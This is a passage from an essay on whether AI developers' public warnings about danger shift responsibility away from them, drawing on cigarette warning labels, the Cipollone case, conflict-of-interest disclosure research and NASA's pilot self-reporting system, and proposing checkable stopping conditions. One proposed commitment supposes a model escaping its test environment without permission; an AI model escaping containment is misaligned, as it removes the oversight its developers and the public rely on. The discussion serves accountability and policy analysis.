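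Disclosing a conflict of interest also differs from warning about a dangerous product. The advisers disclosed a reason to distrust their advice, and most were required to. Developers usually choose to warn people, which gives critics a reason to demand that they stop development. A public warning might therefore make a developer behave better, to avoid looking hypocritical.

On the other hand, if moral licensing is mainly about reputation, as Rotella and colleagues suggest, we would most expect it when famous companies make public statements. The disclosure experiments are a good reason to look for the same behaviour in developers, but only evidence from inside the companies could show that a developer took a greater risk because it had warned people.

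### The label on the cigarette packet

American cigarettes offer better evidence about what a warning can do for a company. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission then planned to require packets and advertisements to state that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer. Congress passed a milder law in 1965, which required every packet from the following January to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law also stopped states from requiring any other health statement on the packet and, for several years, stopped the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. In *The Atlantic*, the journalist Elizabeth Drew called it a quiet victory for the cigarette lobby.

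A later lawsuit made the label's value in court clearer. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983, and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury found that one of them, Liggett, should have warned her of the danger before 1966. But it also found that she had voluntarily and unreasonably exposed herself to a known danger and was 80 percent responsible for her illness, so her estate received nothing. Her husband won $400,000 on a separate claim that Liggett had broken promises in its advertising.

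The US Supreme Court decided the case, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, in 1992. It held that the 1965 law did not block claims for damages. But Congress had replaced that law in 1969 with one that required a stronger label and had a broader clause, barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. The Court held that this clause blocked claims that the companies' later advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings. Smokers could still sue over broken promises, fraud, or a conspiracy to hide the facts. The required warning gave the companies a partial defence, and they could go on selling a product that killed many of the people who used it as intended.

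Here we can see two of the ways laundering could work. The jury treated a smoker as having accepted the risk, although she was addicted and the industry had spent years denying the danger. Congress relieved the companies of some of their responsibility for the wording by taking charge of it.

AI developers don't have this protection. They write their own warnings, and no federal law makes those warnings a defence. The cigarette case is a reason to look closely at any AI bill that would block injured people's claims against a company that had made the required disclosures. Such a defence would be even harder to justify for AI, because most smokers could at least try to quit, while hardly anyone could avoid a catastrophe caused by AI.

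### Why silence would be worse

Before cigarette packs carried warning labels, American cigarette companies reassured their customers, which was worse than warning them. A reader of Newport's blog pointed out that his argument could equally describe fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew that their business endangered the world and worked hard to conceal it. A developer that hid the danger and carried on would expose people to the same harm as one that warned them, and would also deprive them of the chance to prepare or object.

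Newport doesn't advocate concealment, and he wants companies to take full responsibility for any harm they cause. But he praises OpenAI for a paper about how AI will improve people's lives, whose blandness he found a relief. That reaction is fair if the danger isn't real, but if it is, the public should fear a soothing paper from a company that knows better. The Council on Foreign Relations published a commentary that called Anthropic "absolutely right to issue a warning" in June but complained that Anthropic had understated the risks.

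Newport is right that warnings also do harm. He has heard from people who are miserable because of them. A warning that offers readers no way to act may only frighten them, but they are still entitled to the facts.

Warnings can also lead the government to restrict the company that issued them. Anthropic told the White House how dangerous Mythos was. After it released the safer version in June, the Trump administration put the new models on an export-control list, and Anthropic temporarily had to disable access to them. In Newport's view, the government was partly calling the company's bluff. Still, Anthropic lost business because officials took its warning seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are simply good marketing.

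If critics punish the companies that speak up, other companies will learn to keep quiet. Newport predicts that Anthropic's reports may be used against it in court. A cautious lawyer who read that would advise the next developer to publish less. Penalising the dangerous conduct rather than the admission would partly solve this problem. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't let anyone keep flying dangerously. A court or regulator could likewise give a developer credit for disclosing a danger early and still hold it responsible for every later training run.

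### Signs that a warning restrains its author

The clearest sign is a stated stopping condition that outsiders can check. Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but nobody outside the company can tell when it believes that. A more useful promise would be: "If a model gets out of its test environment without permission, we will stop training every model at least as capable, and we will not restart until the embedded evaluators publish their agreement that we have fixed the cause." This specifies what would trigger the stop, which training would stop, and who would judge whether the problem was fixed. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and verify that the companies keep their commitments. They could verify this one.

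In the more hopeful disclosure experiments, disclosure reduced bias when other people could recognise bad advice and penalise it. Cain and Banker object that people can seldom do this in real life. But a developer can make its own failures easy to recognise by stating precisely what it will do. It can also arrange a penalty in advance, for instance by depositing a large sum with a third party, who would give it away if the evaluators reported a breach. A developer that keeps its conditions vague can still claim to have acted in good faith.

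A warning also restrains a developer more when it is about the developer's own system. "AI could kill everyone" spreads the responsibility across an industry. But if a developer says "Our next model may help people to attack hospitals, and we have not yet found a way to prevent it," anyone can ask it to explain what it did next.

Outsiders can compare a developer's warning with its other actions. If the developer gives up a product or several months of training after finding a danger, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1, it has let the danger affect its plans. A developer that calls for strict laws in public but circulates weaker ones in private is asking for credit it hasn't earned, unless it can explain the difference.

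A developer can also drop a condition for pausing just when it would begin to matter, and Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause. To catch this, outsiders need dated copies of every version of a developer's policy. They can then compare the condition in force when a danger appeared with what the developer did.
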